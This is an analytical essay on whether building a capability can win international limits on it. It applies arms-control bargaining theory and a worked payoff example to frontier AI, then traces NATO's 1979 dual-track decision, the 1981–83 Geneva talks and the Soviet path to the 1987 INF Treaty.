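# Building AI capability as a bargaining chip for international limits

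## How building something can win an agreement to limit it

In arms control, a bargaining chip is a programme whose owner is prepared to give it up in exchange for a concession. This idea can lead a government to build the very thing it wants limited, on the reasoning that a rival who is pulling ahead has little reason to accept limits while nobody else is building. Build-to-bargain means starting or expanding a programme to win limits on a rival, while offering to stop if the rival agrees. A dual-track policy means preparing to deploy a weapon while offering to negotiate, as NATO did in December 1979 over new American missiles for Western Europe.

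Most experience with building something to win limits on it comes from nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building it takes compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI systems. A middle power is an advanced economy other than the United States and China, such as Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain or a member of the European Union. Middle powers that wanted limits on frontier AI could not impose them on the United States and China. They could pool their compute, start their own frontier programme, and offer to stop if the two leaders accepted limits. That might win the limits, or it might only add another competitor.

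Limits on AI would be hard to get by any route. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers military uses, gives three reasons: AI has countless civilian applications, it is still changing, and outsiders struggle to check what anyone is doing with it. Lamberth and Scharre still think limits on some uses are feasible, and they list restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way to check compliance.

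### The threat, the offer and the rival's choice

A government that builds to bargain makes both a threat and a promise about its programme. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* define a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the opponent acts in accordance with them. Here the government threatens to finish the programme if its rival carries on, and publicly promises to halt it if the rival accepts named limits that each side can check the other is keeping.

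A threat burdens its maker mostly when it fails, unlike a promise, which he has to keep if it works. A half-built programme is an unusual threat because the builder has to spend money on it from the first day, whatever the rival does.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. Coercion works only if the victim can avoid the harm by complying and would rather comply than suffer it. Schelling was writing about violence. A government facing a new missile force or a new competitor in AI may face a worse position rather than violence, but the structure of the bargain is the same.

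The rival's leaders then have three options. They can accept the limits, or carry on and risk the builder finishing. They can also act against the programme, either by racing so far ahead that it no longer matters or by breaking it with sanctions, export controls, sabotage or pressure on the builder's weakest partner.

### Four tests

Whether the chip has any force comes down to four questions:

1. Does the programme threaten something the rival values?
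2. Does the rival expect the builder to finish it?
3. Does the rival believe that the builder would stop?
4. Can the rival more cheaply outrun the programme or break it?

The builder needs a yes to the first three and a no to the last.

To win limits, a programme has to threaten the rival with a bigger loss than the rival would take by accepting them. Even a large and expensive programme can fail to do this if it only duplicates something the rival doesn't mind others having. The loss from accepting limits also grows with the value of the thing being limited. Lamberth and Scharre point out that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most states have denounced chemical weapons while global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. They attribute the difference to military value, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially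 valuable. If leaders in Washington and Beijing think frontier AI will be decisive, a builder needs to threaten them with a very large loss to get them to accept limits.

The same research also gives a reason to build. It finds that when states hold back, they usually do so because they fear that competitors will respond in kind, which a government with no programme cannot do.

The rival's diplomats and intelligence services judge whether the builder will finish by watching its budgets, engineering progress and the state of its governing coalition. Lamberth and Scharre note that governments may find it easier to ban weapons that their armed forces do not yet rely on, which favours an early deal. But early on, a programme consists mostly of announced plans, and the rival has the least reason to think it will ever work.

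A country that threatens to build something must also convince the other side that it will stop if they reach an agreement. This gets less attention than making the threat believable, and it may be harder. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion in nuclear diplomacy, reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the counting method. Most of these were not threats to build something, so the figures are only a loose guide, but they suggest that even a very powerful country's threats usually fail. The introduction attributes this to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a coercer takes to make a threat more believable tend to make its promise of restraint less believable. A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in.

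Iraq in the 1990s is one of the book's cases. Under American pressure, the government destroyed its programme to make weapons of mass destruction and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything. Its leaders came to think that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq would face sanctions with or without inspectors, and he chose defiance.

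*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* likewise holds that threats and assurances are equally necessary, and that the credibility of assurances depends on a state's power and its reputation for restraint. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* explains that a stronger coercer's threats are easier to believe, but its target also worries more that it will do harm even if the target complies. By that reasoning, a middle power should find it easier than a superpower to persuade others that it would stop building an AI capability in return for limits, but harder to persuade them that it would otherwise finish building it.

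Two complications could remove that advantage. A joint programme has several owners, and the rival needs to believe that all of them would stop. *When Do Threats Work?* lists, among the reasons why targets refuse demands, the fear that a second coercer will go on punishing them after the first has been satisfied. A halt also does not erase what the builder has learned, and may leave the builder with latency, the ability to build a weapon soon without having built it. A rival who makes a permanent concession in return for a pause will want to know how long the pause will last.

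### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the tests fit together. Suppose that continuing without limits or a new competitor is worth 100 to the rival, and accepting limits is worth 70. If the builder finishes, the rival loses 50.

Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the probability of completion. Carrying on is then worth 100 − 50*p* to the rival on average. The rival prefers limits only when that value is below 70, which requires *p* to be above 60%. A rival who thinks completion is 50% likely expects 75 from carrying on and refuses the limits.

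If the rival can also spend 10 on sanctions or sabotage that cut the chance of completion to 10%, its expected payoff is 100 − 10 − 5 = 85. That is more than the 70 it would get from limits, so it coerces the builder instead of negotiating.

| Rival's course | Completion 50% likely | Completion 60% likely | Completion 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on and take the chance | 75 | 70 | 55 |
| Accept limits | 70 | 70 | 70 |
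| Spend 10 to cut the chance to 10% | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The bottom row is the same in every column. If the rival has a cheap and effective way to break the programme, a more determined builder gains nothing unless its determination also makes the programme harder to break. With these figures, the rival would do better to accept limits only if obstruction cost it more than 25. A builder might do more for its bargaining position by spreading its sites or securing its suppliers than by announcing a larger budget.

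The size of the threatened loss matters as much as its likelihood. The rival gives up 30 by accepting limits, so the probability of completion multiplied by the loss from the finished programme has to exceed 30. If that loss is less than 30, the rival is better off refusing limits even if completion is certain. A loss of 35 is enough only if the rival thinks completion is more than about 86% likely.

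So far the rival has trusted the builder's offer to stop. Suppose instead that it sees some chance, *q*, that the builder will secure the limits and finish anyway, which would again lower the rival's payoff by 50. Accepting is now worth 70 − 50*q*, so the rival accepts only if *p*, the chance that the builder finishes if refused, exceeds *q* by more than 60 percentage points. If the rival thinks a formidable builder is 95% likely to finish if refused and 50% likely to finish even if satisfied, the gap is 45 points and the rival refuses. A less imposing builder, at 75% and 5%, has a gap of 70 points and gets its limits. Measures that raise both probabilities equally therefore bring the builder no closer to an agreement, which is the assurance dilemma.

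This crude example treats each government as a single calculating person, but a cautious cabinet might settle at a much lower probability and a reckless one might never settle. It also includes only one rival. If there are two, as in AI, the value of 70 that each places on limits presumably depends on whether the other also accepts them.

The builder can also influence the figure of 70. Limits that also bind third parties, or that leave the rival its most profitable civilian uses, might be worth 85 to the rival. It would then prefer the limits even if its chance of losing 50 were only slightly above 30%.

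### The builder's own preferences

The builder itself must meet two conditions. It must prefer building to giving up with nothing in return, or its threat to build is a bluff. It must also prefer mutual limits to finishing, or its offer to stop is insincere. Suppose giving up this way is worth 0 to the builder, finishing is worth 20 after costs, and mutual limits are worth 40. The builder then means both the threat and the offer. If finishing were worth −10, a well-informed rival would wait for the builder to give up. If it were worth 60, the builder would either accept the limits and look for a way around them or refuse to negotiate.

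A middle power can credibly threaten to build a programme that would hurt it more than its rival. The threat's credibility depends on how carrying it out compares with the builder's other options. *Credible Commitments* sets out to disprove the common belief that a credible threat must hurt the rival more than the builder.

These preferences mostly shift toward finishing as construction goes on, because the money already spent can't be recovered and the remaining cost shrinks. Engineers, ministries and contractors also acquire a stake in the project. This makes the threat to finish more believable and the offer to stop less believable. A rival may believe both for only a short period, and it may not be politically ready to make a deal then.

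### Cooper's case for racing towards limits

Cooper (2025) advocates this strategy in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a research institute in Washington. David Cooper was a Pentagon official for nearly twenty years and then taught at the US Naval War College. He complains that since the early 2010s three American administrations have kept their nuclear forces roughly as they were, replacing old systems with similar new ones, while asking Russia and China for talks. Both countries built up their nuclear forces during that time and declined to negotiate.

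Cooper thinks this was predictable. He argues that a strategic rival will always prefer advantage to stalemate if it believes it can gain and keep that advantage. Arms control offers stalemate, so a rival will sign only once its leaders conclude that superiority is out of reach or too expensive to maintain. He cites China's stated position as support. In 2023, a Chinese embassy spokesman said that China's nuclear strength was far from on a par with that of the United States and Russia, and that the time for joining negotiations had not come. Cooper takes this to mean that Beijing may talk when it has caught up.

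His remedy is limited arms racing. The United States would build enough to persuade both rivals that a race ends in a draw, while proposing a verifiable three-way treaty that sets equal limits at or below current American levels. The steps he suggests for the buildup are fairly small, such as putting 25 to 50 more warheads on existing strategic missiles upon the February 2026 expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces.

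He thinks the order of moves matters. He criticises a Union of Concerned Scientists proposal that the United States first pledge to develop no new tactical nuclear weapons, then withdraw those it keeps in Europe, and then negotiate with Russia over the rest. By his count, Russia already has at least ten times as many of these weapons, and it would have no reason to bargain for restraint it had already received. He also warns that repeated American appeals for arms control will backfire if rivals take them as a sign that the United States is desperate to avoid a race. He compares this to selling a house, where the seller should never let the buyer's estate agent know that he is desperate to sell.

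Cooper wants to lower the 100 in the worked example by convincing the rival that it will never gain the advantage it is chasing. That takes more than becoming a new and unwelcome competitor. The United States can plausibly match Russia or China weapon for weapon, but it is much less obvious that a group of middle powers could convince either AI leader that its lead was worthless.

His most striking evidence is a reversal. In the late 1960s, as Cooper tells it, the United States had a decisive nuclear lead that the Soviet Union was closing, while Moscow seemed to be ahead in missile defence. President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their nuclear forces and give up strategic missile defences. The Soviets refused at the Glassboro summit in 1967. Moscow instead proposed that both sides cut their nuclear forces to equal, lower levels without limiting missile defence, and Johnson's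 administration refused.

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal, the United States was rebuilding, and President Ronald Reagan had launched a research programme on missile defence that worried Moscow. The Soviets now favoured a freeze, and Reagan's administration opposed it because it would lock in a Soviet advantage. Each government had taken the position the other held when the United States was ahead. The administration called instead for cuts to equal, lower levels, with missile defence left out of the agreement, and Moscow refused.

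This is good evidence that a government's view of a limit depends on where the limit would leave it. It is weaker evidence that building wins limits, since neither freeze proposal succeeded. It also suggests a problem for a builder that starts from behind. A freeze favors whoever is ahead, so a leader might welcome one, and the builder would then have won an agreement that kept it permanently behind. *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists advantage, along with disarmament and stability, among the things states have always sought from such agreements. For example, the United States and Britain held Japan to six-tenths of their own naval strength between the world wars.

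Cooper says his account "vastly oversimplifies" the history. It leaves out domestic and bureaucratic politics, differences in doctrine and force structure, the limits on missile defence the two sides agreed in 1972, and the balance of conventional forces.

### Woolf's objection, and what Cooper concedes

Amy Woolf, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy at the Congressional Research Service, had already criticized this reading of the Cold War in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (2020). She wrote that advocates of building up before negotiating usually start with a successful negotiation, look for spending in the years before it, and credit that spending with the result. They are almost bound to find some, because American governments spent on new nuclear weapons through most of the Cold War.

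The method leaves out programmes that led to no treaty and treaties that would have come without a programme, which are the cases that would test the claim. Woolf accepts that nobody can rerun history without the spending, so she does not claim to have ruled out a connection. She says spending was never the sole cause of success and that negotiators may not have needed it in some cases.

Woolf's other objections concern how a buildup is supposed to produce an agreement. The weaker side can respond in ways other than signing. During the Cold War the Soviet Union expanded some forces while agreeing to limit others. Its leaders also had their own reasons to negotiate, including tight budgets, domestic politics and the limits of their technology. A large economy is also not enough to make a threat to build believable. When an American envoy said in 2020 that the United States knew how to spend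 an adversary "into oblivion", Woolf replied that it was not clear that voters would support the spending or that the armed forces would choose to put it into nuclear weapons. Doubts about whether a buildup would be completed would be stronger for a coalition of middle powers, which would have to satisfy several parliaments.

Woolf also notices a tension between two explanations for the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Some analysts credit the commitment that American spending showed, while others say the American defence system was a chip to trade away. Woolf says one weapon could not be both, but in principle it could. A government that prefers agreed limits to finishing the weapon, but would rather finish it than stop for nothing, is both committed and willing to trade. In practice, a rival can't see these preferences and has to judge by speeches and budget votes. If the government tells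 its legislature that the weapon is indispensable and tells its rival that it is open to trade, both have reason to doubt what they are told.

Cooper concedes much of her argument. He calls her fundamental point "certainly valid": domestic politics, economies, leaders and technology all matter, and leverage is never the only influence. He describes his own evidence as circumstantial and acknowledges legitimate questions about cause and effect. But he rejects the idea that the pattern is chance. He writes that correlation often indicates causation, and that the Cold War contains too many coincidences to dismiss. He also notes that some strategists doubt whether states regularly arm in response to each other. That doubt matters more to his argument than he allows, because a rival whose own weapons decisions don't depend on the builder's programme probably won't sign an agreement because of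 it either.

Each argument supports less than its main claim. Cooper plausibly explains why a rival who expects to win a race will refuse limits. Woolf shows that the usual evidence cannot establish that a building programme changes the rival's mind. To settle the question, we need to know what the rival's leaders thought the programme would do to them, whether they expected it to go ahead, and what else was pushing them towards a deal. Both writers try to answer this for the missiles that NATO announced in 1979. Woolf observes that analysts often treat this case as a near-perfect example.

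## NATO's 1979 decision and the missiles deployed in 1983

In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its ageing medium-range missiles with the SS-20. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives its range as 4,000 kilometres and its payload as three nuclear warheads. From bases inside the Soviet Union it could reach most NATO countries, but not Washington or New York. It was mobile, and more accurate than the missiles it replaced. The limits that the American and Soviet governments had negotiated on intercontinental weapons did not cover the SS-20.

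NATO's strategy at the time was flexible response. If its armies were losing a conventional war in Europe, it would use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, then strike deeper into Eastern Europe, and finally the United States would launch its long-range missiles at the Soviet Union. West Europeans had doubts about both the first and last steps. Many of the battlefield weapons were in West Germany and would have devastated it. The last step would bring Soviet retaliation against American cities, and Europeans wondered whether a president would really "trade New York for Bonn". Strategists used the term decoupling for the worry that a nuclear war might stay confined to Europe while the superpowers spared each other. This worry mattered even if nobody expected an invasion, because an ally that doubted the American promise might give way to Soviet pressure in peacetime.

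American officials doubted the military case for new missiles. They told their allies that weapons based in the United States already covered all the targets (Lunn and Williams, 2019, *The Demise of the INF Treaty*). The allies thought this self-serving. British diplomats believed that the West Germans had "overreacted", according to a record in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009), a collection of declassified American documents. The British supported new missiles anyway, to avoid a "problem of confidence". President Jimmy Carter's administration eventually supported them for much the same reason.

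NATO's new missiles began as a way to reassure allies, which made it unclear whether NATO could trade them. Some in the alliance saw the Soviet SS-20 as the problem and could give up the new missiles if the SS-20s were removed. Others thought NATO lacked an option between its battlefield weapons and America's long-range forces, and would want the missiles even if the Soviets scrapped every SS-20.

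Soviet planners seem to have given little thought to how Western Europe would react. One general later said that the SS-20 had let Moscow "hold all of Europe hostage". Burr thinks he was probably exaggerating in hindsight, and notes that the general also admitted the planners had not foreseen some of the consequences. Arva Floyd, an analyst at the State Department, argued in August 1979 that the Soviet military regarded the missile as insurance, since it could destroy NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe if a conventional air offensive failed. If Floyd was right, NATO was about to ask the Soviets to give up a weapon they believed they needed.

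### How NATO arrived at 572

In October 1977 NATO set up a High Level Group of senior officials from national capitals, most from defence ministries. By February 1978 they had agreed that the alliance needed land-based missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet territory. They chose two American weapons: the Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile, and a ground-launched cruise missile, which flies like a small pilotless aircraft and takes much longer to arrive.

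Estimates of how many to deploy ran from a few hundred to several thousand. The officials worried that too few would be unconvincing, while too many would suggest that NATO could fight a nuclear war in Europe without calling on American long-range forces. They narrowed the range to 200–600 and recommended 572. A senior American official told Lunn and Williams that the number was deliberately high "for bargaining purposes with the Soviet Union and ourselves". The 572 were still far fewer than the 3,900 warheads that NATO expected the Soviets to have on comparable weapons by the mid-1980s.

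The group also predicted that this many missiles would give the Soviets enough incentive to negotiate seriously. Burr says the prediction proved wrong, which is accurate for the next four years.

Some allies wanted to negotiate before deploying new missiles, or instead of deploying them. Supporters of the missiles replied that NATO had nothing to trade, and a German official told Lunn and Williams that "we could not talk of arms control until we had a decision for deployment". British diplomats feared that talks would give governments an excuse not to deploy at all. Two American officials advised the Secretary of State in August 1978 that West Germany needed arms control as a "cover" for accepting the weapons. So some of the governments that backed the offer to negotiate mainly wanted to make deployment acceptable at home.

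NATO created a second committee, the Special Group, to work out its negotiating position. In its September 1979 report to ministers, quoted in Lutsch's *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, the group wrote that arms control had to be "a complement to, not a substitute for" new weapons, and that the need for those weapons stood "on its own, independent from arms control".

### The communiqué of 12 December 1979

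NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979, without France. In their communiqué, NATO (1979) announced that the United States would deploy 108 Pershing II launchers, replacing an older, shorter-range Pershing, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. Each of the 572 missiles would carry one warhead.

The United States would also withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads from Europe as soon as feasible, and the new warheads had to fit within the reduced total. Taken literally, this meant removing about 1,572 older warheads. The United States gave up little by agreeing to this, since the Pentagon had wanted to remove these outdated weapons for years. The withdrawal also let governments tell their voters that the nuclear stockpile in Europe was shrinking.

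The ministers backed an American offer to negotiate with the Soviet Union as soon as possible. The two superpowers would negotiate alone, within the next round of strategic arms talks, and would start with land-based missiles of this range. Any limits had to be verifiable and give both sides equal ceilings and equal rights. The demand for equality made the offer hard for Moscow to accept, because the Soviets had hundreds of such missiles in place and the Americans had none. Under any equal ceiling above zero, the Soviets would be removing missiles while the Americans deployed theirs.

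None of the new missiles was ready when NATO made its decision. Britain's defence minister told Parliament the day after the decision that the first deployments should come in about three years (Hansard, 1979), and the plan was to install the missiles between 1983 and 1986. This left time to negotiate, and for Moscow to try to sway public opinion in the countries due to receive them.

Later summaries disagree about whether NATO promised to give up the missiles if the talks succeeded. Lunn and Williams describe a willingness to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment. According to the introduction to *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979) in the online collection German History in Documents and Images, NATO would deploy from 1983 if the Soviets had not stopped deploying SS-20s by then. Neither statement appears in the communiqué.

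The ministers wrote that a decision to modernise, "including a commitment to deployments", was necessary to meet NATO's defence needs, respond to the Soviet missiles, and provide a foundation for serious negotiations. They added that successful arms control could "modify the scale" of what NATO required, and that NATO would examine its requirements in light of concrete results. On this wording, successful talks could reduce the number of missiles, but the ministers neither promised to cancel them all nor set a minimum that NATO would keep regardless.

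The vagueness resulted from negotiation among the allies. Five weeks earlier, the Dutch representative had asked for the internal decision document to mention that a sufficiently successful agreement might lead NATO to suspend its plans, which he called a "theoretical option". The others accepted on condition that the passage kept an "appropriate balance". Lutsch describes this as a paradox, since governments had formally decided that the missiles were necessary but lacked the political will to rule out an agreement that would make them unnecessary. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, accepted that possibility partly because he expected Moscow never to agree to such a deal.

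Woolf's view that NATO wanted new missiles whatever Moscow did is therefore closer to the 1979 text than the later summaries are, although it describes the defence ministries' position better than the Dutch one. The decision was dual-track from the start, but the ministers named no limits that would lead them to halt deployment. A Soviet leader reading it could reasonably conclude that some American missiles were coming whatever he signed.

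Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan less than two weeks later. Burr cites a Russian historian's account that some people in Moscow saw NATO's decision as the "last drop" and felt they had nothing left to lose. That is thin evidence about one motive among several. The invasion led Carter to ask the Senate to delay ratifying the latest strategic arms treaty, and it prevented the further round of negotiations that NATO had planned to use.

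### American missiles on allied soil

The United States would own and operate the missiles. British ministers told Parliament that they did not envisage a "double key", which would require the host government to consent to a launch as well. West Germany turned down a share in operating the missiles on its territory. The United States would also conduct the negotiations, while consulting a special allied committee.

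The allies held a cruder power, which was to refuse the missiles. Five countries had to agree to take them.

| Host | Pershing II | Cruise missiles | Position in December 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 | 96 | Agreed, on condition that another continental ally also took missiles |
| Britain | 0 | 160 | Agreed |
| Italy | 0 | 112 | Agreed |
| Belgium | 0 | 48 | Agreed, but put off implementation for six months to watch the talks |
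| Netherlands | 0 | 48 | Put off the decision until 1981 |
| Total | 108 | 464 | |

A year earlier, West Germany had made it a condition that another continental country also host missiles, and its officials told the Americans that hosting them alone could leave the country politically and strategically isolated. Italy's late offer to take some made the condition easier to meet. Without a second continental host, the alliance might have lost the Pershing IIs as well.

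The Dutch ambassador proposed producing the missiles and deciding whether to deploy them only after the talks had shown results. David Aaron, who represented the White House, called this "artificial and simply not feasible", because the administration could not ask Congress to pay for missiles without a decision to deploy them. The Dutch parliament, however, needed to hear that the missiles might not be installed. A briefing paper had warned American officials in April 1979 that some allies would try to make deployment "hostage to the outcome of arms control negotiations".

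In 1984 the Dutch government, in a compromise with parliament, delayed its 48 missiles from 1986 to 1988 and said it would deploy them only if the Soviets had more SS-20s than on 1 June 1984. This was closer to a real offer to stop than anything NATO ministers had written in 1979, because it included a number, a date and a consequence. It affected less than a tenth of NATO's planned force. The Soviets went on adding SS-20s, and in November 1985 the Dutch government agreed to take the missiles.

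### The talks of 1981 to 1983

The Soviets at first refused to negotiate unless NATO withdrew its decision, but dropped that condition when Schmidt visited Moscow in the summer of 1980. The two sides met that autumn, in the last months of Carter's presidency. The Americans asked for equal limits on both sides' missiles. The Soviets offered a freeze on medium-range weapons in Europe, which would have kept their SS-20s in place and cancelled the planned American deployment.

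Ronald Reagan's new administration spent most of 1981 reviewing its policy. On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option, under which the United States would cancel the Pershing IIs and the cruise missiles if the Soviets dismantled all their SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s, in Asia as well as in Europe. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva at the end of the month.

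The zero option was a public offer to stop, with named limits. The Soviets would have to destroy missiles already in service. In return, the United States would cancel missiles that it had not yet installed and that European voters might still block. This required much more of the Soviets than a freeze would have, so, as in the worked example, they needed to be that much surer that the American missiles would arrive.

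Many people at the time assumed that Reagan meant the Soviets to refuse the zero option. The proposal's supporters and opponents within the administration fit that suspicion, since Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and other Pentagon hardliners backed it while more dovish officials opposed it. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker 2021) describes a growing view among scholars that Reagan had always sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He may have been sincere even if his advisers wanted the Soviets to refuse, but Moscow had no way to tell whose intentions represented US policy.

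The Soviets responded by proposing a phased reduction of all medium-range nuclear weapons in and around Europe. The proposal included American aircraft based there and American sea-launched cruise missiles but excluded Soviet missiles in Asia. In March 1982 the Soviets announced that they would stop deploying SS-20s until the two sides reached an agreement or the first American missiles were deployed. They gave up little because they already had their missiles, and the freeze made NATO look like the side about to break a truce.

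The negotiators came closest to a deal in July 1982, when the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out an unofficial package on a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva. The United States would have 75 launchers in Europe with four cruise missiles each, 300 warheads in all, and give up the Pershing II. The Soviets would keep 75 SS-20 launchers in Europe, with 225 warheads, and freeze the number in Asia.

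The package required each government to make its most important concession. The United States would have had to give up the Pershing II, the weapon the Soviets feared most. Gassert and colleagues report that NATO's experts put its flight time at 15 to 20 minutes, while the Soviets claimed 5 to 8. The estimates differed largely because Soviet warning systems could confirm a launch only after about 10 minutes. Pentagon officials objected to giving up NATO's only fast missile while the Soviets kept theirs, and Reagan agreed. Moscow would have had to accept some American missiles in Europe, which it had always ruled out. Both governments turned the package down, and it never reached the formal talks. Nitze later argued that the episode had at least persuaded Europeans that the Americans were negotiating in good faith.

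Because both capitals refused, it is unclear whether either would have accepted if the other had. By mid-1982 the American programme did have value as a bargaining chip, since a senior Soviet negotiator was willing to discuss large cuts in SS-20s in return for part of it. But the programme already seems to have become harder to trade, because defence officials in Washington had come to see the Pershing II as something NATO needed in its own right.

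Both sides later became more flexible about numbers. The Soviets offered to cut their SS-20s in Europe to match the British and French missiles, which Britain and France refused to have counted. In March 1983 Reagan said he would accept equal numbers above zero as an interim step. But neither side changed its position on the central point. The Soviets wanted to keep some SS-20s with no new American missiles facing them, and the Americans insisted on equality.

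### Protest and the Bundestag vote

The Soviets also had a reason to wait, because European voters might stop the missiles without the Soviets giving anything up. In 1978 Carter had abruptly cancelled plans for the neutron bomb, another controversial weapon intended for Europe. A member of the House of Lords, speaking the day after the Brussels meeting, attributed the cancellation to Soviet propaganda. Floyd had predicted in August 1979 that Moscow would make arms control proposals designed to rally opposition in Western Europe.

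Opposition to the missiles grew quickly. In West Germany, the Krefeld Appeal of November 1980 called on the government to withdraw its consent to them, and by 1983 it had about five million signatures. People held large marches in Italy, West Germany, Britain and Belgium in late 1981. In Britain, a Welsh group called Women for Life on Earth set up a peace camp outside Greenham Common, the air base that was to receive 96 cruise missiles, and women stayed there for years. Nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982.

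The Congressional Research Service puts the number of protesters across Europe in October 1983 at nearly three million, including nearly a million in the Netherlands and around 400,000 in Britain. Such estimates are rough, and other accounts put the main Dutch march, in The Hague, at about 550,000, which would still be close to one in 25 Dutch people.

The movement's members all opposed the new missiles, but they ranged from people who wanted to abolish all nuclear weapons to Social Democrats who wanted to give the Geneva talks more time. They also argued with the government about what to call the policy. Its supporters called it *Nachrüstung*, roughly "catching up in arms", because the Soviets had deployed first. Protesters disputed that order of events, as Gassert explains in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, and preferred *Aufrüstung*, which means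 armament.

The protests probably weakened NATO's bargaining position in one respect, because every large march gave Soviet leaders another reason to think that the missiles might never arrive. But fear of public opposition was also one reason NATO had offered to negotiate. Without the offer, several host governments might not have been able to keep the support of their parliaments.

West Germany's support mattered most to the deployment. Schmidt's coalition collapsed in the autumn of 1982, and his successor as chancellor, the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl, won the election of March 1983 after promising to carry out the 1979 decision and not to give in to the "pressures of the street". Schmidt's own Social Democrats turned against the missiles. On 22 November 1983 the Bundestag approved the deployment by 286 votes to 226. The first cruise missiles had reached Greenham Common a week earlier.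 On 23 November the first Pershing II parts arrived in West Germany, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva.

### The score in late 1983

The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, responded by ending the freeze on SS-20s in Europe and announcing that new shorter-range missiles would go to East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Four years after the Brussels decision, Europe had more nuclear missiles, aimed at more places, with no limits on any of them. NATO had started its programme partly to bring the Soviets to an agreement. In Schelling's terms, its threat had failed because NATO had carried it out.

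The allies who had wanted the missiles for their own sake could reasonably call the outcome a success. All five host governments were still in the scheme, though the Dutch had yet to commit, and the Soviets had failed to split West Germany from the United States. After the Bundestag vote, Moscow could no longer count on European voters to block the programme. The Americans had installed only a small part of the 572 missiles and planned to keep adding more for several years, so they could still trade away most of the programme.

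The Soviets stayed away from the talks until March 1985.

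## Why Moscow signed the INF Treaty in 1987

In January 1985 the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to begin new talks on medium-range missiles, long-range missiles and space weapons. Moscow wanted space on the agenda because Soviet leaders feared that Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), might produce a weapon for a first strike from space. The talks opened in March, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

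### From the return to talks to Reykjavik

Gorbachev thought the arms race was dangerous and was ruining the Soviet economy, but his first sweeping disarmament proposal came from the generals. Savranskaya and Blanton (2021), in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace it to the spring of 1985, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, and a small group of officers secretly drafted a three-stage plan to abolish all nuclear weapons. They waited to present it until Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva that November and learned that Reagan also wanted abolition. Gorbachev announced the plan in January 1986.

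In the first stage of the Soviet generals' plan, the two superpowers would halve their long-range weapons and remove all medium-range nuclear weapons from Europe. This would have removed the American Pershing II missiles while leaving the larger Soviet conventional armies in place, which Savranskaya and Blanton think was the aim. The generals expected the Americans to refuse, much as some of Reagan's officials had expected Moscow to refuse the zero option. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the generals did. According to his spokesman, he also saw that he could "trap" them into supporting deep cuts, since they had written the proposal.

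Reagan wrote in his diary that the United States would find it hard to explain rejecting the plan. Most of his officials and allies wanted him to reject it, and his reply in February addressed only the medium-range missiles.

At the Reykjavik summit on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French missiles and agreed to remove all SS-20s from Europe. According to the official American account, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), each side could keep missiles carrying 100 warheads outside Europe. Gorbachev also accepted on-site inspection in principle. But he made all of this conditional on limits on SDI, which Reagan would not accept, and the summit ended without an agreement. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan complained that the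 Soviets had taken "a major step backward" by tying everything to killing SDI.

### Taking the missiles out of the package

Gorbachev's fear of SDI faded over the following months. Soviet scientists told him the technology would not work, and the two summits had made him less suspicious of the Americans. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, called publicly for a separate missile agreement.

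An argument about American politics persuaded Gorbachev. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote to him that the Republican right was strong and a presidential election was approaching. If Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was still in office, Yakovlev argued, he should first sign one on medium-range missiles, and soon.

The Politburo met the next day. In the notes of the meeting, published as the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gorbachev says the Geneva talks are reaching a dead end and complains of American "insolence". Gromyko suggests taking the SS-20s out of the package, calling this a step backwards but under new conditions. The Politburo agreed, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

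The Americans presented a draft treaty on 4 March and the Soviets presented theirs in April. Shultz then went to Moscow, where Gorbachev agreed to give up the Oka, a new missile that NATO called the SS-23. The Soviets had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the draft's lower limit of 500 kilometres, but Shultz told Gorbachev that if the Soviet Union kept it, the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. This concession angered the Soviet military more than any other.

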